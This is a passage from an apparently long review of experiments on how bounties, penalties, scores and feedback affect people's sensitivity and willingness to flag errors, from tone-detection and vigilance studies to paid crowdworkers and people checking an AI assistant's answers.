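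Their criticism is about practice, but it also affects what we can learn about pay. A bounty that persuades someone to review for months may make them better through practice, which an afternoon's experiment would miss. Practice can also make a bounty look more effective than it is. A grader who finds more errors in a second batch, once the bounty is offered, may just have become used to the work, so a fair test needs other graders who review both batches without the bounty.

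A forced-choice experiment is a good way to test whether pay improves detection itself. The listener hears two intervals, exactly one of which contains a tone, and has to say which. Being more willing to report a tone doesn't help, because the listener must pick one interval on every trial. A listener may still prefer the first interval to the second, but this bias has little effect on the score. With a d′ of 1.28, a listener with no preference is right 82% of the time, and one who chooses the first interval on 59% of trials is still right 80% of the time.

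In one series of three such experiments, the tone was equally likely to be in either interval and both intervals carried the same payoff. The stakes changed every 50 trials and were either zero, 0.1, 0.5 or 1 cent. Higher stakes produced a noticeable rise in correct answers in one experiment, a statistically significant rise in another, and no effect in the third. The researchers suggested that tiny sums might work only if the experimenter convinces the listener that they matter. The gains are hard to explain as a change of criterion, so they count against the view that motivation never affects detection.

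Errors in these experiments also tended to follow other errors, which suggests that listeners' attention varied. Suppose a listener with a d′ of 1.28 stops paying attention on one trial in ten and guesses. Their score falls from 82% to 79%, and their measured d′ falls to 1.12. If money kept them attentive, both figures would recover without any change in their hearing.

This kind of improvement is limited. In another listening task, strong motivating stimuli improved detection by less than making the tone one or two decibels louder would have. Listeners also performed more alike, as expected if motivation mainly helps people performing below their limit. A bounty should therefore help a careless reviewer more than one already trying hard.

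The forced-choice payments rewarded every correct answer, whereas a bounty rewards only finding an error. In *Payoff Changes Sensitivity by Modulating the Processing Style*, Krol and El-Deredy (2012) tested a payoff that, like a bounty, favoured answering "yes". They laid one photograph over another and asked people whether the target photograph dominated. Sensitivity was significantly higher when the payoff favoured "yes" than when it was neutral or favoured "no". Krol and El-Deredy suggest that people trying to confirm the target found it easier to ignore the other picture.

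If that is right, paying for flags could change how a reviewer reads as well as how readily they object. A reviewer trying to show that a proof is wrong may test steps that a reader following the argument would accept. But if the two bell curves differ in width, d′ can also change when only the criterion has moved. For example, if the curve for targets is 20% narrower than the other, lowering the criterion by half a standard deviation raises the calculated d′ by 0.125.

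### Paying more for rare targets

Wolfe and colleagues had people search imitation baggage scans for tools that were present in 50%, 10% or 1% of the images, and found that people were more likely to miss a tool when tools were rarer. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023) note in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* that the same thing happens to newly trained airport screeners and to experts reading mammograms.

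Studies disagree about whether money can undo the effect of rarity. Navalpakkam and colleagues found that a larger reward for correct detections restored performance on rare targets, but Won and Leber, and separately Clark and Gilchrist, reported contradictory findings. Hadjipanayi and colleagues ran online experiments, each with 36 people, in which participants searched for three possible targets under a time limit. When the rarest target earned the most, people found rare targets faster and missed fewer of them than when all three earned the same. Rarity still had a stronger influence than reward. However, the incentive was weak. Participants received a flat £4 and earned points that bought entries in a £25 lottery.

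A bounty might help by paying people to search longer, but they would still miss some rare targets. Collins and Schmidt (2026), in *Long-term memory and visual working memory targets exhibit distinct sensitivity and criterion*, note that people fail to recognize rare targets even when looking straight at them. Hadjipanayi and colleagues describe an experiment in which nobody could stop searching early, and people still did worse on rare targets. Likewise, a referee who has read only sound lines for an hour may read a faulty one carefully and still accept it.

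Feedback also affects how people respond to rare targets. In a search for a letter T among Ls, 106 people who were told after each trial whether they were right missed more targets when targets were rare. Another 98 people did the same search without feedback. When targets were rare, their misses did not reliably increase, but they raised more false alarms, perhaps because they suspected they were overlooking some targets.

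A reviewer paid by bounty learns which flags the adjudicator accepted and rejected, but not which errors they missed. The reviewer therefore learns caution from repeated rejections, without any information about misses to correct it. Neither group of searchers received this kind of one-sided feedback, so it is hard to say which group a paid reviewer would resemble.

### From faint tones to flawed arguments

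The findings about the criterion probably carry over to reviewing. A listener who is unsure whether a tone played and a referee who suspects a missing assumption both have to decide whether to report it, and both have reason to report more readily when the penalty for a false alarm is small. The findings about sensitivity are a poorer guide, because extra effort helps a listener much less than it helps a referee. The listener hears the tone once and can do little beyond paying attention, while the referee can work the algebra another way or look up the theorem that a doubtful line relies on. A bounty that pays for that work could raise d′ considerably, even though the same money would barely improve a listener's hearing.

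Referees can miss errors because they lack knowledge, which is rarely a problem for people detecting tones. A referee who has never learned that a theorem requires a continuous function will not notice that the function in the proof has a jump, however much they are paid, unless they also study because of the pay.

The lamp-watching task resembles proofreading a long document. In another of Bergum and Lehr's experiments, trainees caught 82% of the lamp failures, so the signal was usually visible to someone who was looking, and many of the misses were probably lapses of attention. If the early gain and quick fade are typical, a bounty will help most with the first pages of a long review, and short sessions with breaks may help more with the rest.

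In these experiments, a tone was either played or not, and a lamp either lit or failed to light, so participants could not earn money for nitpicks, which are true but unimportant. They also didn't have to persuade an adjudicator, because the experimenter had created every signal and knew the right answer before they responded.

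## Laboratory experiments that reward overall accuracy

A person who loses money both for missing a target and for reporting one that isn't there has little to gain from simply reporting more. Esterman, Grosso and colleagues (2016), in *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*, used stakes of this kind in a ten-minute attention test. Photographs of cities and mountains faded into one another, with a new one every 0.8 seconds. Participants had to press a button for each city, which made up nine in ten photographs, and hold back for each mountain. Mountains were the rare targets, so holding back for a mountain counts as a hit, pressing for one is a miss, and not pressing for a city is a false alarm.

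Each person started with $18 and lost 25 cents for every mountain they pressed for. Under that rule alone, someone who never pressed would have kept the full $18, so Esterman and colleagues also deducted 25 cents when a person correctly held back for a mountain but hadn't pressed for the city before it. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, someone with hit rate H and false-alarm rate F keeps about $18 × H × (1 − F), so pressing every time or never pressing earns nothing.

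A false alarm, which meant skipping a city, cost much less than a miss. It lost money only if a mountain came next, which happened about one time in ten, so the average cost was 2.5 cents. But cities were nine times as common as mountains, so the two risks nearly balanced. The most profitable criterion was close to c = 0, which favours neither response.

In another version of the task, only one mountain, marked with a green border, affected participants' pay. Anyone who pressed when it appeared lost the whole $18. The researchers told participants that it would appear at a random moment, but it always appeared after ten minutes.

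### How much d′ rose

Eighteen people who began with the 25-cent version had a higher d′ than 18 people who did the task without a reward in the same laboratory's 2014 study. The gap was about 0.74 standard deviations (a measure of how much people differ from one another), but with groups this small, the true gap could be from almost nothing to about 1.4. The 2014 study also tested three rewards: finishing sooner, earning money, and earning money with regular reports of the running total. The rewarded groups had a higher d′ and steadier reaction times than the unrewarded group.

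A later experiment tested the same 18 people with and without a reward. Their d′ was 2.87 with no money at stake and 3.76 when they could lose $18 on one mountain. The rewarded session always came second, so practice may explain some of the gain. Another 18 people did the $18 version twice, and their d′ rose from 3.05 to 3.36. That rise could be chance, but if practice adds about 0.3, it accounts for about a third of the first group's gain.

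Comparing only first attempts avoids the effect of practice. People new to the task had a d′ of 3.05 with $18 at stake and 2.87 with nothing at stake, a difference that chance could easily produce in groups of 18. Yet in a separate experiment, people doing the task for the first time with $18 at stake clearly outperformed the unrewarded group from 2014. Money probably helped, but the size of the effect is very uncertain from these experiments.

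They also leave some doubt about what improved. Esterman and colleagues report d′ but not the separate rates of the two mistakes, so we can't work out how the criterion changed. People also press so often in this task that pressing becomes a habit. *Beyond detection rate* notes that other researchers think such tasks measure the ability to stop a habitual response as well as attention. A grader who ticks one sound step after another may similarly find it hard to stop when a wrong one appears.

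### Why attention fades

The 25-cent stakes raised d′ but did not stop it from falling during the session. In the group that began with those stakes, d′ fell by about 0.08 per minute, much as it had in the 2014 study, where it fell at similar rates for rewarded and unrewarded people.

Psychologists disagree about the cause of this vigilance decrement. On the resource-depletion account, watching closely uses up a limited supply of attention that only rest restores. People might use more of the supply for a reward, but the reward can't refill it. On the opportunity-cost account, people still have attention available but move it to whatever seems most worthwhile, and after a few minutes of cities and mountains, their own thoughts start to seem more worthwhile than the task.

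Esterman and colleagues reasoned that small losses leave less and less money at stake as the session goes on, whereas the threat of one large loss keeps the whole $18 at risk until the end. If people weigh costs and benefits, that threat should keep them attentive. It did so in all three groups that had already done the task once, and their d′ hardly changed over ten minutes. Among newcomers, d′ fell by 0.105 per minute in one group but by only 0.033 in another, a decline that could be due to chance.

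The stakes may not have been as constant as Esterman and colleagues describe. In the 25-cent version, every minute put about $1.80 at risk. But if people expected the $18 mountain at a random moment in a 12-minute session, the first minute put only $1.50 at risk on average. After ten minutes without the mountain, the next minute put $9 at risk. Rising stakes might have made people try harder just as their attention began to fail, which would be consistent with depletion.

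Other evidence counts more directly against depletion. Esterman and colleagues describe an experiment by Hopstaken and others in which performance declined over two hours and then recovered when the experimenters offered a reward, so people evidently still had attention to give. But money may not be the whole explanation either. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) conclude in *Advances in vigilance research* that no single theory yet accounts for the decline.

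A bounty on each error resembles the 25-cent version, because reviewers can earn about the same amount on every page. It may therefore improve a reviewer's work overall without preventing a decline over a long document. Making a large part of the fee depend on an unannounced check is closer to the $18 version, and might keep reviewers more alert towards the end.

### A score after every block

People may also watch more carefully if they simply learn how well they are doing. In the first experiment in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026), 595 students watched characters flash on a screen for 40 milliseconds each. They had to press the spacebar for a zero and ignore a D, whether normal or reversed. The nine-minute session had five blocks, each with 15 zeros and 75 other characters.

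After each block, half of the students saw a score equal to their hit rate minus their false-alarm rate, as a percentage. The rest saw only that the block was over. Both groups had the same ten-second pause, and neither earned money for accuracy.

As with the $18 rule, someone who always presses or never presses earns nothing under this score. A missed zero lowers the score by 6.7 points and a false alarm lowers it by 1.3, the same five-to-one ratio as a $10 bounty with a $2 penalty. Because one character in six was a zero, blind presses break even at this ratio.

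Robison and colleagues ran two further experiments with sessions twice as long. The table shows how students who received scores differed on average from those who did not. (The published results list c with its sign reversed; here, as before, a lower c means a greater readiness to respond.)

| Difference with feedback | Experiment 1 (595 students) | Experiment 2 (99 students) | Experiment 3, first half (281 students) |
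| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hit rate | +6 points | +13 points | +0.6 points |
| False-alarm rate | −1 point | +0.4 points | −0.2 points |
| d′ | +0.39 | +0.55 | +0.05 |
| c | −0.09 | −0.22 | −0.01 |

In the first experiment, students with feedback caught more zeros and raised fewer false alarms, as in case B, where the grader becomes sharper. Because false alarms fell, the small drop in c does not indicate greater suspicion. The second experiment produced a larger gain in hits, and its slight rise in false alarms could easily be due to chance.

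Feedback also slowed the decline. In the first experiment, d′ fell by 0.17 per block without feedback and by 0.03 with it. Part of the difference arose because d′ jumped in the feedback group after the first block, when students saw their first score. From the second block to the last, d′ fell in both groups, but less with feedback. In the longer second experiment, d′ fell by about 0.12 per block without feedback and 0.06 with it.

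The third experiment found no benefit. Some students received scores throughout, some for the first half only, and some never, but all three groups performed similarly and showed similar declines. These students attended Notre Dame, a much more selective university than the two in the earlier experiments, and they did better at the task even without feedback. Robison and colleagues combined the data and found that feedback helped students with low scores on reasoning tests the most and hardly helped those with the highest scores. They looked for this pattern only after the third experiment found no benefit, and the universities may differ in other ways. Still, the pattern fits the evidence from listening tasks that motivation mainly helps people who are performing below their limit.

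### Feedback compared with money

*Regulating Mind-Wandering and Sustained Attention with Goal-Setting, Feedback, and Incentives* (Robison, 2018) tested feedback and rewards on the same task. Participants watched a paused stopwatch for about half an hour and pressed a key as soon as it started running, after a wait of two to ten seconds. In one experiment, feedback improved their performance and reduced mind-wandering, whether or not they also had a specific goal. In another, neither money nor the chance to leave early improved performance, although people who could leave early said that they were more motivated and that their minds wandered less.

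The task measures only reaction time, so d′ can't be calculated from it. Everyone also saw their reaction time after each press, so even the people offered money had some feedback. Still, the results make it hard to assume that money must work better than a score just because people value it more. Rewards do sometimes help with this kind of work. Robison and Nguyen reported in 2023 that competition and rewards nearly eliminated the decline in performance over time, and Robison and colleagues list several other studies in which rewards improved vigilance.

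Feedback might help partly because people may not notice when their attention slips. With feedback, they can see their score fall and try harder. A bounty gives them much less of this information because it doesn't reveal the errors they missed.

Accurate information can't be the full explanation, because in some earlier experiments that Robison and colleagues review, people improved when they received false feedback unrelated to their performance. The feedback may have reminded them of the task or made them think someone was watching. Encouragement seems to do less. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, describe early work by the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who found that feedback could reduce or eliminate the decline but that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

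Feedback may also have better lasting effects than pay. Soldiers who trained with feedback to spot improvised bombs did better on a later test without feedback than soldiers who had trained without it. Several other studies also found that the benefit lasted, though not all did. By contrast, Bergum and Lehr's trainees did worse after their pay stopped than people who had never been paid.

### When false alarms are too rare to count

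When people raise almost no false alarms, their measured d′ can be higher without any real improvement. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of errors and flags only 0.1% of sound steps, which gives a d′ of 3.93. On a batch with 75 sound steps, the reviewer will usually raise no false alarms. Because d′ can't be calculated from a rate of zero, researchers substitute a small number. Robison and colleagues used 1%. Recording 1% instead of 0.1% lowers the reviewer's measured d′ from 3.93 to 3.17 with no change in the reviewer's ability.

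The same substitution can make a change in criterion look like a change in sensitivity. In the table, a reviewer flags more readily after an employer introduces a bounty, but the reviewer's true d′ stays at 3.93.

| | Before the bounty | After the bounty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hit rate | 60% | 80% |
| True false-alarm rate | 0.012% | 0.1% |
| True d′ | 3.93 | 3.93 |
| Recorded false-alarm rate | 1% | 1% |
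| Measured d′ | 2.58 | 3.17 |

The employer would see 20 more hits per 100 errors, no extra false alarms, and a rise in d′ of 0.59. This apparent gain in sensitivity arises entirely because false alarms are too rare to show up in the batch.

Thomson, Besner and Smilek made this argument in 2016 about a change in the opposite direction, the vigilance decrement. They argued that people who become stricter during a session can seem to lose sensitivity. They had people watch a stream of words online and press a key for four-legged animals. Some of the other words were lures, which named animals without four legs and drew more false alarms. Sensitivity seemed to fall over the session when the researchers counted every wrong press, but when they counted only wrong presses for lures, people became stricter but no less sensitive.

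Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, replied that near-zero false alarms distort measures of the criterion as well as sensitivity, because both are calculated from the hit and false-alarm rates. A lack of false alarms therefore can't show that an apparent loss of sensitivity isn't real. They also objected that the participants worked unsupervised, wherever they liked. They objected to the lures mainly because three kinds of item need two boundaries, one between ordinary words and lures and another between lures and targets, so a single d′ no longer describes the task. Reviewing has a similar structure if nitpicks lie between sound work and serious errors.

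Fraulini and colleagues accept that rare false alarms are a limitation and that shifts in criterion may contribute to the decrement. But they think it is premature to dismiss a loss of sensitivity, and cite a 1995 review of 42 studies that found such a loss in a wide range of tasks. That review can't settle the matter, because false alarms were rare in many vigilance studies, as Klein and Feltmate note. Klein and Feltmate also cite advice from 1970 to use targets faint enough to keep d′ between 1 and 2, and to aim for false-alarm rates above 2%. Esterman's participants had a d′ of around 3 or more, well above the recommended range.

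A change in criterion is a less plausible explanation for the effects of feedback. In Robison and colleagues' first experiment, the hit rate of students without feedback fell by about 3 percentage points per block, while their false-alarm rate rose by about 0.4 points. If they had only become stricter, both rates would have fallen. Students with feedback also had more hits and fewer false alarms than those without it, which a change in criterion alone can't produce. The second experiment is less clear because false alarms barely changed. Still, if a lower criterion alone had raised hits from 65% to 78%, the false-alarm rate should have risen from 3% to about 7%, but Robison and colleagues observed an increase of only 0.4 points.

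### Lapses

Even a real gain in d′ can come entirely from fewer lapses, because a d′ computed from one hit rate and one false-alarm rate can't distinguish lapses from poor judgement.

McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, separated them by varying how obvious the targets were. Someone who is paying attention should almost never miss a blatant target, so such misses indicate lapses. Plotting the share of "yes" responses against how obvious the target is gives an S-shaped curve. A stricter criterion moves the curve sideways, weaker sensitivity makes it less steep, and more frequent lapses lower its top. Among 99 young adults, all three changes appeared between the first and last parts of the session.

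Later studies have cast doubt on the loss of sensitivity. In a preregistered replication, *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023) attributed most of the decrement to criterion shifts and lapses. In *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026) found changes in criterion, lapses and guessing, but not in sensitivity. If people mostly keep their ability to tell targets from non-targets, rewards and feedback may work largely by keeping them attentive.

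A simple calculation shows how far this could explain the feedback results. Suppose an attentive student presses for 80% of the zeros and 2% of the other characters, which gives a d′ of 2.90. If the student stops paying attention on one trial in five and presses for nothing on those trials, the rates fall to 64% and 1.6%. Measured d′ falls to 2.50, and c rises from 0.61 to 0.89. Feedback that ended these lapses would raise the hit rate by 16 percentage points, the false-alarm rate by only 0.4 points, and d′ by 0.39, and would lower c by 0.29.

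Those changes look much like the ones in Robison and colleagues' second experiment. In their first experiment, false alarms fell, which needs a further explanation. Students may have judged the characters better, or they may have pressed at random during some of their lapses and stopped doing so when they had scores to watch. We can't tell which, because the experiments did not include targets of different strengths.

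Money may also help most when attention has already slipped. In *Dissociable Effects of Reward on P300 and EEG Spectra*, a study of brain activity during a long visual task, a monetary reward improved accuracy and reduced omitted responses only when participants' vigilance was low.

Reviewers may lapse less often than people watching for flashes. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley gave 180 people a task that required some thought. Every 1.5 seconds, participants saw four three-digit numbers and judged whether the set came from normal or malicious activity on a computer network. Malicious activity produced higher numbers on average, but the two ranges overlapped. Over 12 minutes, the estimated lapse rate rose from 5% to 7%, but participants became better at telling the two kinds of activity apart. Their hits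 and false alarms hardly changed.

If lapses are that rare, ending them won't improve error detection much. An attentive grader who flags 70% of errors and 10% of sound steps has a d′ of 1.81. If that grader lapsed on 7% of steps and guessed "wrong" on just over half of those, as in the last part of that experiment, measured d′ would be 1.61, so perfect attention would add only 0.2. But a reviewer in the third hour of checking a long proof may lapse much more often than someone doing a 12-minute task.

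### One-sided and two-sided stakes

Experiments that changed the payoff for one outcome more than another mostly shifted the criterion. When money or scores depended on both misses and false alarms, d′ often rose. This difference makes sense in theory, because if responding without looking earns nothing, looking carefully is the main way to do better. This suggests that an employer who also penalizes false flags, or regularly tells reviewers how many errors and how much sound work they judged correctly, has a better chance of getting careful reading than one who pays only for errors found.

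The comparison is between different tasks, though, and Levine's result is an exception. When he increased the penalties for both misses and false alarms, his listeners became stricter about reporting a signal but no better at detecting one. Penalizing both kinds of error therefore doesn't guarantee better detection. The effect may depend on the size of the penalties, whether people get feedback, and how much their attention was wandering to begin with.

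A fair test would give several groups of reviewers the same batch of work, containing both blatant and subtle planted errors. One group could receive a flat fee, another $10 per confirmed error, another the same bounty with a $2 penalty, and another a flat fee with regular scores. A reviewer who attends to 80% of the steps and, when attending, catches 98% of blatant errors and half of subtle ones would catch 78% of the blatant errors and 40% of the subtle ones overall. Attending to every step would raise those rates by 20 and 10 percentage points, respectively. Checking each step more thoroughly would mainly help with subtle errors, because an attentive reviewer already catches nearly every blatant one.

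## Experiments with paid annotators and reviewers

People find more typos when a large enough bonus depends on how many they find. Ho, Suri and colleagues tested this in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015) on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. They inserted 20 common spelling mistakes into articles of 500 to 700 words and hired 1,000 workers at 50 cents each to look for them. For each typo, a worker had to give the line number, the misspelled word and the correct spelling.

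Some workers could earn an extra $1 by finding 75% of the typos that other workers found. On average, they found 1.3 more typos than workers paid only 50 cents. Workers who received the extra $1 regardless of how many typos they found also found 1.3 more. Only about half the workers offered the conditional bonus earned it, so it cost roughly 36 cents per additional typo, compared with 77 cents for the unconditional bonus.

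A threshold bonus like this rewards searching differently from a per-error bounty. If the other workers found all 20 typos, a worker earned $1 for finding the fifteenth and nothing for any other. Someone who expected to find eight had no financial reason to look for a ninth, whereas a bounty of 5 cents per typo would have paid for it. In practice, the workers did not know how many typos there were or how many the others had found, so most of them had some reason to keep looking.

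In a further experiment with 585 workers, Ho and colleagues varied the threshold for earning the bonus. Workers found 1.2 more typos with the 75% target than with no bonus. They found 1.1 more with a 25% target, although that gain could more easily be due to chance. A 100% target led to no clear improvement, perhaps because some workers thought the bonus was out of reach and gave up.

Another group could earn the dollar by finding five typos. This was almost the same target as 25%, since a quarter of 20 is five, but the workers did not know that. They found 1.9 fewer typos than the 25% group and about 0.8 fewer than the workers with no bonus, though they did not stop reading any earlier. They may have found fewer because the stated target made five seem like enough. A bounty avoids that problem because reviewers earn more for each additional error they find.

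The size of the bonus mattered too. Among 451 workers with a 75% target, a bonus of 5 cents had little or no effect. Across bonuses from $0 to $1, each extra dollar was associated with 1.4 more typos found, and the gains shrank as the bonus grew.

Ho and colleagues counted only real typos. They did not report how many correctly spelled words the workers "corrected", and the bonus carried no penalty for doing so, so a greater willingness to correct doubtful words could explain some of the gain. Suppose a worker catches half the typos and wrongly corrects one in 1,000 correctly spelled words. If greater willingness alone led the worker to catch 1.3 more typos, false corrections would rise from about 0.6 per article to 1.0. That difference would be too small to notice in one article, but it would add about 70 false corrections across a group of roughly 170 workers, so a count would have been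 informative. Most of the gain was probably real, because spelling leaves less room for doubt than most reviewing and each report took some typing.

Their next task is better evidence, because workers could not earn a bonus by calling everything an error. Workers saw 20 pairs of pictures, ten identical and ten with small differences, and one group earned an extra $1 if they classified at least 80% of the pairs correctly. This group gave more correct answers than any other, including people who received a guaranteed $1.50.

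Even here, a better-placed criterion could explain a little of the improvement. A worker with the earlier grader's d′ of 1.28 and c of 0.64 would classify 14 of the 20 pairs correctly. Moving the criterion to zero would raise that to 14.8 with no change in d′. Ho and colleagues did not separate hits from false alarms in this task either.

### Why an unconditional dollar also worked

The proofreaders worked harder even though they would get the dollar anyway. Ho and colleagues think this was because the workers did not regard any of their pay as certain. An employer on Mechanical Turk can reject a piece of work, which leaves the worker unpaid for it and lowers their approval rating.

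To test this, Ho and colleagues told half of the 1,000 proofreaders that they would get the base payment if they found at least one typo. The first typo always appeared within the opening lines, so this payment was almost guaranteed. Among workers with no bonus, those given this guarantee found 1.5 fewer typos than those without it. Among workers who received the unconditional dollar, those given the guarantee found 1.3 fewer.

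Ho and colleagues describe the worker as choosing the quality of work that maximizes

p × P(base) + b × P(bonus) − cost of effort,

where p is the base payment, b is the bonus, and the two probabilities are the worker's own guesses about getting paid, which rise with quality. If the fee is certain, P(base) is 1 however careless the work is, and raising p gives no reason to be careful. If the worker fears rejection, raising p does. Gratitude for an unexpected gift might have explained the result as well, but in the picture task people who knew about the higher fee in advance did about as well as people who learned of it after accepting the job.

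A bonus should therefore increase the number of errors found more among people whose fee is guaranteed. When proofreaders were offered a conditional bonus, guaranteeing their fee made no significant difference to how many typos they found. If it made no difference at all, the bonus led workers with a guaranteed fee to find about 2.8 more typos, roughly double its effect on the others. Salaried editors, and referees paid regardless of what their reports say, are closer to the guaranteed group.

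### Tasks where trying harder helps

Performance pay can improve work only if extra effort improves it. Camerer and Hogarth reviewed 74 papers on laboratory experiments and found that performance pay tended to help with tasks where effort matters, such as memorizing, clerical coding and solving problems. Ho and colleagues call such tasks "effort-responsive" and used time spent as a rough measure of effort. Among workers without a bonus, each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more typos found, or 0.17 more correct picture pairs. If the extra time caused the extra finds, the bonus had the same effect as about three more minutes of proofreading.

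They then tried two tasks in which slower workers did no better. In one, 220 workers transcribed handwriting, and some were offered a $1 bonus for getting 90% of the words right. The bonus made no significant difference, but workers without it already got 95.2% right, which left little room for improvement. On the harder of the two handwriting samples, accuracy was 92.3% without the bonus and 93.5% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

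In the other task, 400 workers transcribed short recordings of people with heavy accents. Workers without a bonus got 75.4% of the words right, so they had plenty of room to improve. None of three bonuses, for 80%, 85% or 90% accuracy, had a detectable effect. Replaying a recording may not help a worker who cannot make out a word.

Ho and colleagues recommend a cheap pilot before offering a bonus. The employer pays a few people a flat fee, plots the quality of their work against the time they took, and offers a bonus only if the slower workers did clearly better. To run this pilot with reviewers, the employer needs some work whose errors it already knows.

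The pilot's results can be misleading, because conscientious people may both read slowly and spell well, and paying a careless person to read slowly might not help as much. Randomly assigning people to shorter and longer sessions would avoid this problem. An employer should also plot false alarms against time, because if slower reviewers find more errors but also raise many more false alarms, a bonus may increase both.

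### Bonuses that made little difference

Several experiments on Mechanical Turk found that higher pay did not improve the work. Mason and Watts reported in 2009 that workers who earned more per task completed more tasks but did them no better. They attributed this to anchoring, the tendency to judge an amount by the first figure one sees. Better-paid workers thought their work was worth more, so they felt no better rewarded than the others.

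Ho and colleagues explain such results differently. In their account, people in the earlier experiments had little fear of having their work rejected, either because the task was easy enough to do well at low pay or because the instructions made clear what the employer expected. Higher pay therefore gave them little extra reason to do better work.

*Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared 14 social, financial and mixed incentive schemes. Most made little difference. The bonuses may have been too small, at 3 cents on base pay of 30 cents. Workers did better when their pay depended on predicting other workers' answers. This scheme needs no answer key, but it rewards agreement, which would be a problem for a reviewer who finds an error that everyone else missed.

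Small rewards can even do harm. In an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini, students answered 50 questions from intelligence tests. They did better with a large enough payment for correct answers than with none, but worse with a very small one. This looks like crowding out, and a bounty of a few cents per error could have the same effect.

Bonus size also made no difference in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (Yin, Chen and Sun, 2013). However, the smallest bonus was 4 cents on a base payment of 1 cent, and there was no group without a bonus. Perhaps even 4 cents was enough to get people's full effort. Workers did respond to changes in the bonus, improving when the second task's bonus was larger than the first's and doing worse when it was smaller. An employer who starts with a generous bounty and later cuts it may therefore get worse reviewing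 than if they had paid the lower rate from the start.

### Paying for every mark

*Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues, 2013) reports the most direct test of paying people for each item they flag. It used a task from Planet Hunters, a project in which volunteers search for planets around distant stars by looking for dips in graphs of the stars' brightness, recorded by the Kepler space telescope. A star dims slightly when a planet passes in front of it, but its brightness also varies for other reasons, so people can easily miss a real dip or mark a false one.

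Mao and colleagues used 1,000 graphs, 250 with up to six simulated dips each, inserted by astronomers, and 750 with no known dips. On Mechanical Turk, 356 workers drew boxes around anything that looked like a planet. Some earned about 2 cents per box, some about 3.3 cents per graph, and some 8 cents per minute. No payment depended on accuracy. The table also includes volunteers from the original project, who used a slightly different interface and may have spent part of their time on additional questions.

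| | Paid per mark | Paid per graph | Paid per minute | Volunteers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average hourly earnings | $4.80 | $5.58 | $4.80 | none |
| Seconds per graph | 28 | 21 | 35 | 50 |
| Marks per graph | 1.90 | 1.38 | 1.35 | 1.25 |
| Hit rate (recall) | 48.5% | 45.4% | 49.7% | 51.8% |
| Precision | 63.5% | 66.0% | 71.3% | 65.6% |
| False marks per 100 real dips | 28 | 23 | 20 | 27 |

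The last row follows from the two above it, if nobody marked the same dip twice. Workers paid per box drew about 40% more boxes than those paid by the minute but found slightly fewer of the real dips, so they were worse at telling real dips from false ones, not just more willing to draw boxes. They also had the lowest precision of any group at every level of difficulty. They spent less time on each graph, which probably made their judgements worse.

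The difference between workers paid per mark and those paid per graph looks more like a difference in how readily they marked dips than in how well they detected them. For every 100 real dips, workers paid per mark found three more and made four or five more false marks. The difference in hits was clearest for the faintest dips, where workers paid per mark and volunteers found the most and workers paid per graph found the fewest. Workers paid by the minute had the best hit rate for obvious dips.

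There must have been many more false marks than these figures suggest. The published precision almost certainly covers only graphs that contained simulated dips. If it covered every graph, the other numbers would imply eight to ten dips in each of those 250 graphs, but the maximum was six. If they averaged three, workers paid per mark would have drawn about 1.8 boxes on each empty graph, compared with 1.1 for workers paid by the minute. On the same assumption, precision over all the graphs would have been about 19% with payment per mark and 28% with payment by the minute. An adjudicator has to read the flags on sound work too, so the cost of running a bounty depends on these lower figures.

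Still, workers drew far fewer boxes than someone who cared only about money would have. Mao and colleagues expected such a person to keep drawing boxes, so they capped the number at eight per graph, but the average stayed below two. In an earlier pilot that paid 4.5 cents per mark, more than twice as much, workers drew about the same number, 1.96 per graph. As with Levine's listeners, a higher reward for a detection seems to have had little effect on the criterion. Many workers said they stopped because they worried about the quality of their work, often because they feared rejection.

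Payment per mark also did not keep people searching. Workers paid this way spent a median of nine minutes on the whole job, compared with 18 for workers paid by the minute at the same average hourly earnings. In theory, a bounty paid only for real errors should lead to longer searches, but these workers could earn as much from a careless box as from a careful one.

A bounty that pays only for confirmed errors should therefore do better than Mao and colleagues' payment per mark. If false flags carry no penalty, however, the bounty should still encourage extra marks, but less strongly than in this experiment.

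### Checking an AI's answers

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in 2025 or 2026 that varied how much people, expert or not, were paid for each error they found in AI-written answers, code or proofs. Researchers have varied other kinds of payment, mostly with non-experts recruited online.

The clearest improvement comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* by Shaw (a different Shaw) and Nave (2026). They gave people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer and an AI assistant that they had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In one experiment with 450 people, half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. The others got neither the money nor the feedback.

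Among people who consulted the assistant, those with money and feedback rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also rejected fewer of its correct answers, 7.8% compared with 12.4%. If rejecting a wrong answer counts as a hit and rejecting a correct one as a false alarm, d′, which measures how well people told wrong answers from correct ones, was about 1.2 with money and feedback and 0.3 without them, a large gain. But the experiment cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, because everyone who could earn the money also got feedback. Unlike a bounty, the payment also rewarded accepting correct answers as much as rejecting wrong ones.

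Money without feedback helped fact-checkers much less. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, people judged whether sentences written by the company's Gemini model were accurate. Some could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. On a set of 280 sentences that were difficult for an AI fact-checker, people working unaided were right 67.3% of the time without the bonus and 68.9% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. They spent longer on each sentence when they could earn the bonus, so they may have tried harder without becoming much more accurate.

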